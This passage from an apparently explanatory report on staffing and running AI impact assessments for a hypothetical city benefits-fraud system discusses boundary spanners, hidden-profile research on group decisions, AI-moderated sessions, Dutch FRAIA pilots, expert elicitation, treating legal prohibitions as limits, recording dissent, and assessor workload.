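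Relations improved when junior consultants started meeting the publisher's staff directly. The two groups learned each other's vocabulary and together wrote descriptions of what the website should do. But when the consultants told the staff their doubts about the plan's value, the coordinator reprimanded them for going outside the hierarchy. An assessment could go wrong in the same way if the data scientist were reprimanded for telling the lawyer directly about a gap in the test data.

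Levina and Vaast conclude that a boundary spanner must take some part in the work of both groups, and that each group must accept her as someone who can negotiate on its behalf. She must also want to link the groups, which usually means she expects to gain more from doing so than from staying loyal to one. Even then she may not succeed, because success also depends on other people. A formal appointment can help by giving her standing and access, but someone who doesn't want to link the groups can use the same title to stop others from doing so.

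An assessment team could easily repeat another problem from the website project. Graphic designers joined late, couldn't make sense of the joint descriptions, and sometimes threw them in the trash. The consultants who had become good at working with the publisher had lost touch with their own colleagues. If the city's lawyer, data scientist and boundary spanner meet every week, they may produce a summary that is clear to them but makes little sense to a caseworker.

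Two projects are too few to show how often appointed spanners fail, and the insurer may have had advantages besides Dominique. But the researchers watched the work as it happened, which gives better evidence of how a link between specialists forms than a survey would.

### Linking work in AI teams

In AI, people often linked specialists before anyone appointed them to do it. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners in various roles at 17 companies. The practitioners did what the researchers call bridging work to overcome differences in how each role understood fairness, applied it to a product and evaluated it. Their employers were unaware of much of this work.

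Practitioners whose companies gave them few resources attached fairness work to tasks colleagues already had to do, such as privacy assessments, or expressed it in the numerical measures engineers were used to. They worried that this compromised the work. Their worry seems justified for the city, since an assessment limited to numbers from the model test could leave out the harm of a six-week delay.

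The study is now mostly of historical interest, because companies have since created more dedicated positions. But the 2026 review of responsible AI research showed that these positions haven't removed the need for someone to link the specialists.

Some later research has tried to put part of the translation into the assessment document. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, developed a report template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, revising it over five rounds and testing each version with new people. Another 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts then compared a report written with the template to one with a more typical structure. They found that the new report was more complete and covered a broader range of impacts. But they rated both reports as adaptable to different roles,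 so designing the template together did not clearly make it easier to share between professions.

### A one-page card for several professions

The same research group ran a larger test with a shorter document. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that summarizes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and models, and shows where people can report problems. They began by dividing 12 people (five developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public) into three focus groups, each with all three kinds of participant. Each person sketched a card, and the researchers derived eight requirements from the discussions, such as plain language and a clear way to report a problem.

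They then tested the card online with 235 people in the United States, of whom 65 were developers, 65 were compliance experts and 105 were members of the public. Each participant read the card for one supermarket system and a full report for another. One system let customers pay by face recognition, and the other read license plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

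| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public who used the card scored higher on average than developers and compliance experts who used the report. A city that wants comments from applicants as well as lawyers therefore has a good reason to write a short version.

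The scores probably favored the card somewhat, because an email got full marks if it made a clear recommendation and used varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card shows these topics at a glance. The scoring measured how well people used the information they had, and a well-argued email could still support a bad decision. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions, and Bogucka and colleagues say it shouldn't replace detailed reports.

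Participants also worked alone. The experiment shows that several professions can use the same page, but a developer and a compliance expert could both write excellent emails about a system's "accuracy" and mean different things by it. In Carlile's terms, the card clearly helps when professions use different words, and it may help when they attach different meanings to the same word. The study didn't test whether it helps people with conflicting interests reach agreement.

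The city's boundary spanner could use a card to start conversations with the specialists. For example, the card might show that about 44 in every 1,000 honest applicants will wait six weeks for their money. The lawyer, the caseworker and the data scientist would each explain in a sentence what that figure means for their own question. If their explanations conflict, the boundary spanner knows where to start. Each specialist should approve the line that summarizes their work, and the full answers should be attached for anyone who needs more than one page.

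### Choosing the person

A city could easily choose the wrong person by promoting its most respected specialist. Levina and Vaast warn that stars in one field may be unwilling to become beginners in another, and suggest that someone less distinguished can be a better choice, as long as others accept her as a negotiator. The city's equality lawyer also has her own answers to defend, so she shouldn't decide how to summarize the objections to them.

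Brandeis University's *Boundary spanner role*, a practical guide that draws mainly on research in hospitals and airlines, adds that a good boundary spanner communicates and negotiates very well, is assertive with a good sense of timing, and can handle confidential information. She also has to tolerate having several bosses. One manager in the guide recalls knowing at once that a candidate was wrong for the job when the candidate said "I can't work for two bosses." These are practitioners' opinions about care coordination, but they fit an assessment well, since the benefits office and the legal office will both expect her loyalty.

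The city could check most of this before appointing anyone:

- **Contacts.** Ask a few caseworkers, lawyers and data staff whom they would call for help outside their own office. Somebody who appears on all three lists already has the connections.
- **Translation.** Give the candidate a page from the data team and ask her to explain it to the lawyer. The lawyer then explains it back to the data team, which says whether it is still correct.
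- **Willingness to ask.** Include something in the page that the candidate can't know, and see whether she asks about it or guesses.
- **Interests.** Find out whether her bonus, budget or next promotion depends on the system's launch.

Suppose this leads the city to choose A. Lund, the benefits policy officer. She was a caseworker for six years and now writes the requirements for the benefits software, so she knows the data team. She has seldom worked with the equality lawyer, but a few meetings could fix that. A bigger problem is that her boss, the head of benefits, wants the fraud system. Somebody else should judge her work linking the specialists during the assessment. The city should also replace her as deputy for question 1, so that she doesn't have to relay her own answer to other people.

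The privacy officer is the obvious alternative, and her broad knowledge would be useful. But if she has answered whole assessments alone for years, she may be tempted to keep doing so and consult specialists only when she is stuck. The translation test might reveal this habit if she guesses at what she doesn't know.

### What the role needs from the organization

The person in this role first needs time. Brandeis University advises adequate staffing and fewer cases per boundary spanner, so that each case gets more attention. It also expects the role to help most where groups are most divided. If Lund is the city's only boundary spanner, she should therefore spend her time on the fraud system and leave the press-release tool to a single assessor.

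She also needs access to both sides' files and meetings, including the early meetings where people say what worries them. The official who commissioned the assessment should announce that she may ask any specialist for an answer, and that specialists may contact each other without going through her. The second rule is just as important, because she will sometimes be ill or busy, or will misunderstand something.

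The work also has to count toward Lund's career. On the website project, the consultants who linked the two companies advanced, while the designers were moved to other projects and couldn't put the website in their portfolios. Skill at linking two particular departments may be worth little to another employer, so an ambitious data scientist has reason to avoid the role unless her employer rewards it. The city could include the work in Lund's annual review and ask the specialists, as well as her boss, how well she did it.

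### Signs that the link has failed

The clearest warning sign is that a specialist's answer changes without her review. Suppose the equality lawyer writes, "The difference is probably unlawful unless the city shows that a milder method would fail." In the finished assessment, someone shortens this to say that the legal review "found no unlawful discrimination, provided the city considers milder methods". That person may have meant only to make the sentence more readable, but the city now has to consider milder methods rather than prove that they would fail.

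The city can prevent this by keeping the original answer next to the plain-language version, with the specialist's approval of both. Other problems are less visible in the document but easy to check while the work is going on:

| Sign | What may have happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer and the data scientist have never spoken | The boundary spanner has become a bottleneck | Whether either of them has tried to contact the other |
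| No answer has gone back to its author with a question | Someone is collecting answers without comparing them | Whether dependent answers use the same figures and definitions |
| Every disagreement ends the way one department wanted | The boundary spanner represents that department | What the other side says about how it ended |
| Caseworkers don't recognize the effects described in the summary | The core group has lost touch with them | Who read the summary before it went out |

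The second sign is the easiest to mistake for good work. On the city's list, four of the nine questions depend on at least two others, so a few answers should come back with questions even if every specialist is excellent. If none do, the project leader should pick two linked questions, such as 5 and 8, and ask each specialist to explain how the other's result affected their own.

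## Running the joint sessions and combining the judgments

When the city's specialists meet, they may approve a system they should refuse, even if between them they know everything they need to judge it. Groups tend to discuss what all their members already know, so a fact that only one person knows may never come up, or may come up once and then be dropped.

### What a group leaves out

Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, decisions in which the best option becomes clear only when group members pool facts that each holds alone. In the original experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. All three descriptions also included neutral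 facts.

In 18 groups, every student read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student knew all four of A's bad points but only two of its good points, which differed from student to student. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although their members had all eight good points between them and knew that their descriptions might differ.

Discussion didn't correct the error. In the version where most of the facts everyone knew favored B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% after it. Across the experiment, 25 groups began with three of their four members favoring the same candidate, and 24 of those groups chose that candidate.

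The students had to discuss the candidates from memory, so a team with notes might do better. But the effect has held up well. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). A 2009 meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, described by Jarrett (2009), found that groups spend most of their time on information their members already share.

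Time spent discussing what everyone already knows may do little to improve the decision. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about information that all members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

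### Four approvals that add up to a refusal

Suppose four of the city's specialists have read the same briefing on the fraud system. It says that the system catches 120 frauds a year, that the same number of random checks would catch about 10, and that the law allows the city to score applicants for this purpose. Each specialist also knows something the others don't:

| Specialist | What only this person knows | Why they would still approve |
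|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Honest people in the smaller group are at least 2.3 times as likely to get a flag | The city may have a good reason for the difference |
| Equality lawyer | Such a difference is probably unlawful if a milder method would do nearly as well | Nobody has mentioned a milder method |
| Fraud investigator | Letters asking applicants to confirm their income would catch 90 frauds without delaying payments | The system catches more |
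| Caseworker | Most households fall behind on rent in the fourth week of a delay | She assumes there is no other way to catch the fraud |

If the four specialists vote now, they will all approve the system. If they first combine their facts, they will see that it catches only 30 more frauds than the letters would. To catch those 30, the city would delay payments to 880 honest applicants, or about 29 for each extra fraud. Each specialist had been thinking of about 7, which is 880 divided by all 120 frauds the system catches. Most of the delayed households would fall behind on rent, the smaller group would bear more than its share of the delays, and the lawyer now knows of a milder method. The team should advise the city to reject the system.

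Counting the votes differently would not have helped. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person alone would vote "guilty", so any weighting of their votes would produce a guilty verdict, even though the pooled evidence favors innocence by three facts to two.

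### What a moderator can do

The obvious remedy is a moderator who asks quiet members what they know. Two large experiments tested this and got different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event in a ten-minute text chat. Each group's 30 facts together favored one city, but each member's own facts favored another. Some groups had no help, and others got a reminder to share information, a human moderator or an AI moderator. Groups moderated by the AI, GPT-4o, mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. The AI often drew out facts by calling on members by name.

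The extra facts didn't improve the decisions. Among groups with the AI moderator, 23% chose the best city, compared with 30% of groups with a human moderator and 31% of groups with no help, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Yet 63% of the AI-moderated groups would have chosen the best city if they had added up the good and bad points they had mentioned. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish between discussing information and processing it, and these groups had trouble mainly with processing it.

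Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI moderator in a study of 138 groups of three, each choosing a job candidate. The moderator, based on GPT-5, had no information about the candidates. It intervened only when it judged that a message would help, either to summarize the discussion, to prompt a quiet member, or to argue for another candidate if the group was agreeing too fast. With the moderator, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

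Part of that gain may come from easier agreement, since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. The task was also easier because the members' facts pointed to different candidates, so they seldom shared a wrong favorite. The city's specialists all lean toward approval, which is closer to the situation where moderators made no difference. Their moderator should therefore take the team back through the facts before anyone decides.

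Neither experiment used professional moderators, and both used strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when everyone had all the clues, but when each member had unique clues, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. This is another reason to introduce the people in the city's directory to each other before the first session.

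### The FRAIA pilots

The fullest account of joint sessions on real AI systems is *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), which describes the sessions and participants' feedback from 15 Dutch projects. Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, guided the projects through the FRAIA in 2023. Most were at municipalities, but two provinces, the tax administration and the Education Inspectorate also took part. One project was still unfinished when the paper was written.

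The standard format took five hours, with two two-hour sessions followed by a one-hour session on fundamental rights. The introduction and evaluation took another half hour each. Most organizations spread the sessions over three days, some used two, and a few did everything in one. Straatman and colleagues recommend leaving one to two weeks between sessions. If more than a month passes, participants forget what they discussed. If all the sessions are on one day, they have no time to cool off after an argument or to invite someone they turn out to need.

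A moderator from outside the organization led the discussion while someone typed the answers into the form. In the sessions that Rijks ICT Gilde ran, the form was on a large screen, so people could correct an answer immediately. The moderators had no stake in the system and felt free to end a discussion or ask basic questions about things participants took for granted. Participants said they valued this. Online participants struggled to break into a conversation between people in the same room, so Straatman and colleagues prefer everyone to attend in person.

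Sessions had between three and twenty participants. Small groups sometimes lacked the knowledge to answer a question. Some organizations invited only the people they needed to answer the questions, so nobody was there to challenge the answers. In large groups, a few people led the discussion while the rest were merely present, and those who didn't know the case slowed the session with long debates about the meaning of words. One participant who had been told to attend said "I don't really understand why".

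Straatman and colleagues disagreed about the ideal group size, but eventually advised having four to eight people per session on average and changing the group between sessions if necessary. Hidden profile research gives some support for keeping groups small. According to Sharika and colleagues, larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on information everyone already has, and they don't necessarily make better decisions. The city's group would have six people: the four specialists, the head of benefits and one person new to the case. A moderator and a note-taker would also attend.

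Five hours was ample for many projects, and some finished early. Others ran out of time, especially when participants still had choices to make about the system. Participants often discussed data quality or the algorithm's performance only in the abstract. Rijks ICT Gilde wanted to examine these topics in more detail, while Utrecht University thought the organization should do that afterward. The city should do most of this work beforehand, because nobody can calculate error rates by group in a meeting. It should also consider a longer session on rights, since Blijden and colleagues later found many incomplete answers in that part of the form.

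These pilots show how to organize a session, but they are weak evidence that the sessions improve assessments. The organizations volunteered, which probably made the feedback more favorable and very controversial systems less likely to appear. Almost all the systems already existed, so refusing one would have meant abandoning finished work. Straatman and colleagues helped run the sessions, and they collected opinions rather than measuring the quality of the completed forms. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a peer-reviewed article on the same projects, is also based on its authors' experience as facilitators.

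### Cancer meetings

Medicine has much more experience with joint decisions. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses in many hospitals meet every week to agree on each cancer patient's treatment. A 2011 systematic review by Lamb and colleagues, *Quality of Care Management Decisions by Multidisciplinary Cancer Teams*, found that doctors made most of these decisions using clinical information. Nurses seldom had an active role, and teams rarely discussed what the patient wanted.

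The city's caseworker is in much the same position as the nurse. She knows how people live with a decision, but she has stories to present alongside the data scientist's table. The moderator should therefore not only invite her to the meeting but also ask for her facts early, before the discussion centers on error rates.

Time was also short. In *Meeting Patients' Needs* (2017), the charity Cancer Research UK reported that more than half of the discussions it observed in British meetings lasted less than two minutes. That may be enough for a patient whose treatment follows a standard protocol, but not for a complicated case. An organization that skips triage and sends every AI tool to the same committee could end up with similarly rushed discussions.

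### A procedure for the session

The following procedure draws on these findings, though no study has tested all of it on AI risk assessments:

1. A few days before the session, the specialists each write down the answer to their own question, their evidence, and whether they think the city should go ahead. They also list any facts that the others may not know. Only the moderator sees these notes.
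2. The session starts with the facts that appear in only one person's notes. Their owners explain them, and the note-taker puts them on the screen. Nobody gives an opinion on the system yet.
3. The team discusses how each fact affects the other answers, following the dependencies in the city's list of questions. If everyone agrees quickly, the moderator asks someone to argue the opposite.
4. Each specialist privately writes a second judgment and names the facts it depends on. The moderator then shows the team both sets of judgments.

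Writing notes before the meeting helps specialists contribute. Research summarized in *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* found that people are more likely to mention facts only they know if asked to recall relevant information beforehand. But specialists can't always tell which of their facts are new to the others. The investigator, for example, may assume that everyone has heard about the letters. The moderator should therefore compare the notes herself rather than rely on the specialists' own lists.

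The first judgments stay private because an early majority is hard to reverse, as the 24 groups of students showed. People may still defend a private judgment that they formed from a few facts. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people discounted information that went against their initial preference. A team could avoid this by collecting only facts in step 1, but then nobody could see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Calling the first judgment provisional is a reasonable compromise.

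The fourth step is for the groups that mentioned the right facts and then ignored them. If the lawyer still wants to approve the system, she has to say what she makes of the letters.

Arguing the opposite in step 3 also has a drawback. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored option, made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal conflict. The paper recommends the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism. The moderator can reduce the friction by giving the role to someone who supports the system, so that nobody mistakes the arguments for that person's own views.

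People from different fields also need some common background. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, ran a workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks, with moderated groups of four or five people from different fields. Discussions sometimes wandered or stayed abstract because participants lacked shared basic knowledge, and the organizers suggest better background material or an introductory session. The brief cross-training when the people in the city's directory first meet should cover most of this background.

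### When several people can answer the same question

The city has one expert and a deputy for most of its questions, but it may employ dozens of caseworkers who could estimate how many households would miss a rent payment. Structured elicitation is a way to collect such estimates without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result.

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This can continue for several rounds, and the experts never have to meet.

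*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study of 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts, run from September to November 2025. Experts rated the severity of each risk by spreading 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of the ratings and anonymous comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%).

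The experts gave these ratings only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. All the experts could also name the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th for worry but only 20th for severity. People may worry more about familiar problems outside their field, but the gap could have other causes, since worry and severity aren't quite the same thing.

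Restricting the raters doesn't guarantee good estimates. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than generalist forecasters do. The city's caseworkers could have the same bias, because they remember the families who called in tears better than the families who coped. They should check their estimates against a sample of case files.

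The IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the private estimates but adds a discussion. Experts first look into the question and estimate privately, usually giving a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. They then see each other's numbers, discuss why they differ, and privately estimate again. A coordinator averages the second estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree.

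Suppose four caseworkers estimate how many of the 880 wrongly flagged households would miss a rent payment. In the first round, their best guesses are 200, 250, 300 and 600, with a mean of about 338. The caseworker who said 600 explains that private landlords in her district don't allow late payment, and that many benefit applicants have moved there since the last rent increase. The others hadn't known this. In the second round, they guess 350, 400 and 450, she stays at 600, and the mean rises to 450. The discussion was useful because it added this information, which the city should record next to the estimate.

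IDEA is probably more practical than Delphi for this team because four caseworkers can do it in an afternoon. Delphi suits a frontier developer that needs opinions from biologists in several countries who will never meet in person.

### Averages that hide the expert

Averaging works less well when the raters know different things. Suppose the data scientist, the lawyer, the investigator and the caseworker rate the harm of a six-week delay from 1 (negligible) to 5 (very serious). The caseworker rates it 5 and the other three rate it 2. The mean is 2.75 and the median, the middle value, is 2. If the city's form requires action at a score of 3 or higher, the delay would not require action under either measure.

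But the 5 came from the caseworker, the only one of the four who has seen what a delay does to a family. The other three had little evidence to judge by and chose a low number. Using either average treats her knowledge as an outlier, and the median would be the same if she had given a 2.

The city could give her rating more weight, but someone would have to choose the weights. With 70% for her and 10% for each of the others, the result is 4.1, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that three people guessed. It is better to let only people with relevant knowledge rate the harm, as Saeri and colleagues did, and to offer "don't know" as an answer. The others can still question her reasons.

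The caseworker could also be wrong, and a single rating wouldn't reveal the mistake. Her deputy from another office should rate the harm separately. If the deputy gives it a 3, the two should review case files together instead of settling on 4.

A team that must report several ratings should show all of them, with each person's name and evidence. For some of their ratings, Saeri and colleagues used a strict test of consensus that required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The ratings 2, 2, 2 and 5 fail because only 75% are within one point. With four people, any such test amounts to checking whether somebody disagrees, which is useful to do before calculating a mean.

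### A prohibition is not a low score

Many forms score each kind of judgment and average the scores. Suppose 5 is the best score, 1 is the worst, and a system needs an average of 3 to pass. The city's system gets 5 for technical quality, 4 for its effects on applicants, 4 for ethics, and 1 for legality because a statute prohibits it. The average is 3.5, so the system passes even though it is prohibited.

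Giving the law more weight doesn't solve this. If the other three scores are all 5 and legality has a weight of *w*, a prohibited system scores:

*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 5 = 5 − 4*w*

This is at least 3 whenever *w* is 0.5 or less, so the system would fail only if the law had more than half of the total weight. But with a weight of 0.6, a perfectly legal system with the worst possible score on everything else would get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and pass.

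The legal answer should therefore come first and act as a limit. If the law prohibits the system, the city has to change it or drop it, however well it performs. If the law permits the system, the team then weighs the other judgments. The lawyer will often say the system is legal only under certain conditions, for example if the city shows that a milder method would fail. Those conditions should go into the decision word for word, and the system shouldn't start until the city has met them. When the lawyer is unsure, the city can ask for a second opinion, but it shouldn't turn her doubt into a score and average it with the others.

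In the workshop described by Batalis and colleagues, policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal required legal powers that the government body in the exercise didn't have. The group revised the proposal into something the body could do, rather than marking it down.

Passing the legal limit doesn't make a system acceptable. In some of the FRAIA pilots, the team found no effect on fundamental rights but found ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for the system. Straatman and colleagues also note that an organization shouldn't necessarily go ahead after a favorable result, while a disproportionate effect on rights is a reason to change or stop the system.

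Scores are more useful for comparing options that are all legal. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied how mixed teams could choose among early ideas for AI products by weighing their benefits against technical, financial, user-acceptance and ethical risks. A strong score on one of these can make up for a weak score on another. The city could compare the letters, the system and random checks this way once the lawyer has ruled out anything prohibited.

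### Recording dissent

Suppose that after the discussion three of the city's specialists want to refuse the system, but the fraud investigator still wants to approve it. If the team writes only that it "broadly agreed", the official who reads this won't learn the investigator's reason, which may be a good one.

A short entry is enough to preserve it:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | 7. Could the city catch similar fraud with less harm? |
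| Dissent | "The letters will catch far fewer than 90 once people learn how to answer them." |
| Evidence | An earlier letter campaign, which found half as many frauds in its second year |
| Kind of disagreement | Factual |
| Effect if correct | At 45 frauds, the system would catch 75 more than the letters, with about 12 wrong flags for each extra fraud instead of 29 |
| What would settle it | A trial of the letters over two years |
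| Team's reply | The earlier letters always asked the same questions, and the new ones would vary |

The investigator should write the dissent himself, and nobody else should edit it. The official can see from the arithmetic how much the result depends on the disagreement. If the result would be the same either way, the entry can be much shorter.

It also helps to record whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk were mostly about facts, which better evidence could resolve, while those about who is responsible for it were mostly about values. A trial of the letters could show whether the investigator is right, but it can't settle how many honest applicants it is acceptable to delay to catch one more fraud. If the caseworker and the investigator still disagree about that after seeing the same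 facts, the team should write down both positions and send them to the official who has the right to decide.

The record should also list, for each question, who agreed, who disagreed, who felt unable to judge and who was absent. Otherwise, "no objection" from the lawyer could mean either that she checked the figures and accepts them or that she missed the session.

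## Sizing the workload

The joint session on the city's fraud system takes eight people five hours, counting the moderator and the note-taker. That is 40 person-hours, excluding preparation. A city can manage this once, but 60 such assessments a year would take 2,400 person-hours, or one and a half full-time jobs if a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year.

### Counting hours for each specialist

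Preparation could easily double the total. Suppose each of the four specialists spends ten hours before the session running tests, reading case files or looking up court decisions. This would add 40 hours per assessment and bring the yearly total to 4,800 hours, or three full-time jobs. The ten-hour average is invented, and the data team would need far more time for the fraud system.

The city should add up the hours separately for each kind of expertise rather than hire any three people, because the specialist who runs out of time first limits how many assessments it can complete. The equality lawyer spends 15 hours on each assessment, ten preparing and five in the session, so 60 assessments would take 900 hours of her year. If her other work leaves 640 hours, she can complete 42, however many data scientists the city employs.

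Triage helps her more than it helps most of her colleagues. Suppose it sends the 60 systems to the following places:

| Result of triage | Systems a year | Person-hours for each | Total hours | Equality lawyer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 15 | 80 | 1,200 | 225 |
| One assessor plus named specialists | 20 | 18 | 360 | 80 |
| One assessor | 25 | 6 | 150 | 0 |
| The triage itself | 60 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
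| Total | | | 1,770 | 305 |

The 18 hours consist of ten for the assessor and four for each of two specialists. Even on the cautious assumption that the lawyer is one of the two every time, she needs less than half of her 640 hours. The city should replace these figures with its own after five or six assessments, since people are usually bad at guessing how long their work takes.

### Why a nearly full schedule causes long waits

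A yearly total doesn't show how long a department will wait for an answer. Suppose the city's privacy officer reviews short requests, such as triage forms and updates to old DPIAs, and can complete five a week on average. In the simplest model of a queue,

mean time from arrival to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both numbers per week. If four requests arrive each week, the average request takes 1 / (5 − 4), or one week. If 4.75 arrive, it takes 1 / 0.25, or four weeks. About 19% more requests make the wait four times as long. At 4.9 a week it would be ten weeks, and at five or more there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing.

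This happens because requests arrive unevenly. The officer can't use a quiet week to review requests that nobody has sent yet. In a busy week the extra requests pile up, and she can clear them only in the working time that new requests leave free. With 4.75 arrivals, that is only 5% of her time.

The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that one reviewer takes them in order and finishes each before starting the next. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, that the reviewer is never away, and that nobody withdraws a request. If every review took the same time, the averages would fall to 0.6 and 2.1 weeks. If departments sent their requests just before a budget deadline, the waits would be longer. The formula gives long-run averages. If an officer starts with no backlog, waits could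 take more than a year to get close to the four-week average, so the first few months may look fine.

Slow work needs more slack than quick work. Suppose the equality lawyer can complete one opinion a week and gets 0.8 requests a week. She is 80% busy, like the privacy officer with four requests, but her average turnaround is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five weeks instead of one. A manager who sees that she has a free day each week might give her more cases. If she were 95% busy, her average turnaround would be 20 weeks.

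### Overload, conflict and ambiguity

Too much work is only one reason for a late or careless answer. The lawyer with 60 assessments and time for 42 has role overload. Role conflict means facing contradictory demands. Lund, the benefits policy officer who links the city's specialists, faces it if the head of benefits wants her summary by Friday and the lawyer wants her to hold it until the data team has repeated a test. Role ambiguity means not knowing what the job requires. Lund would have this problem if nobody had told her whether she may send a specialist's answer back. A second lawyer would reduce the overload but would not resolve the conflict or the ambiguity.

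Ambiguity seems to harm performance most. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples covering 35,265 employees. All seven stressors had a negative average correlation with performance, and the strongest were for role ambiguity and situational constraints (obstacles such as a supplier that won't share its test data). HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* reports on a newer meta-analysis of 515 studies and nearly 800,000 workers, which also found that ambiguity was the most damaging of the three role stressors.

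Gilboa and colleagues found a negative correlation between overload and performance, which was stronger for managers than for other employees. But *Role Overload and Work Performance* cites several meta-analyses that found no significant relationship. It suggests that some people treat a heavy load as a challenge and work harder while others see it as an obstacle, so the effects could cancel out on average. The number of assessments the city finishes may therefore not fall when its assessors have too much to do. An overloaded privacy officer might even finish more of them but put less thought into each.

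The effect on people is clearer. Bowling and colleagues (2015), in *A meta-analytic examination of the potential correlates and consequences of workload*, combined 336 sets of results and found that people with heavier workloads had worse psychological and physical well-being. QIC-WD's *Role Stress* (2022), a research summary for child welfare agencies, covers the other two stressors but describes the relationships in words:

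| Stressor | Relationship with performance | Relationship with strain |
|---|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | Moderate, negative | Moderate with burnout, modest with wanting to quit |
| Role conflict | Modest, negative | Moderate with burnout and with wanting to quit |
| Role overload | Negative in Gilboa and colleagues, not significant in several other meta-analyses | Workload correlates mostly at −0.20 to −0.39 with well-being, 0.16 with wanting to quit and 0.07 with absence |

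The burnout results for ambiguity and conflict come from studies of mental health professionals, and the results for overload come from studies of workload in general. None of them concern AI assessors. They are also correlations, which may arise because exhausted people judge their jobs more harshly.

Heavy workload, role conflict and role ambiguity often occur together. In Bowling's results, workload correlated at 0.44 with role conflict and at 0.28 with role ambiguity. A manager who hears that Lund is overwhelmed should therefore ask how many hours she works, what she is waiting for, and who disagrees about it. According to QIC-WD, employees in workplaces with more formal rules report less ambiguity but no less conflict. The city's directory of experts may help Lund know whom to ask, but someone senior still has to decide whether the head of benefits or the lawyer gets her way on Friday.

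### The load on the person who links the specialists

The linking role can produce all three kinds of stress. *A multilevel investigation of antecedents and consequences of team member boundary-spanning behavior* (Marrone, Tesluk and Carson, 2007) starts from earlier findings that teams benefit when members deal with outsiders, but that the members who do this tend to be overloaded.

The study apparently grew out of Marrone's (2004) dissertation, *Cutting Across Team Boundaries*, which covered 171 full-time MBA students in 27 consulting teams. Each team spent three months on a real problem for a local or regional organization. The teams mostly managed themselves, combined different professional skills, and had to satisfy both a client and faculty advisers. In those respects they resembled an assessment team, but unlike the city's lawyer, the students didn't have other jobs competing for their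 time.

Marrone and colleagues found that team members who did more boundary spanning had more role overload, which reduced the team's viability, roughly its ability to keep working together. But when they compared whole teams, members of teams that did more boundary spanning had significantly less overload.

Both can be true at once. Suppose a member's overload, on an invented scale, equals 3, plus 0.2 for each hour a week that she spends on linking, minus 0.3 for each hour in the team's average. Three teams of three could then look like this:

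| Team | Linking hours of each member | Overload of each member | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, little linking | 0, 0, 6 | 2.4, 2.4, 3.6 | 2.8 |
| B, much linking, shared | 4, 4, 4 | 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C, much linking by one person | 0, 0, 12 | 1.8, 1.8, 4.2 | 2.6 |

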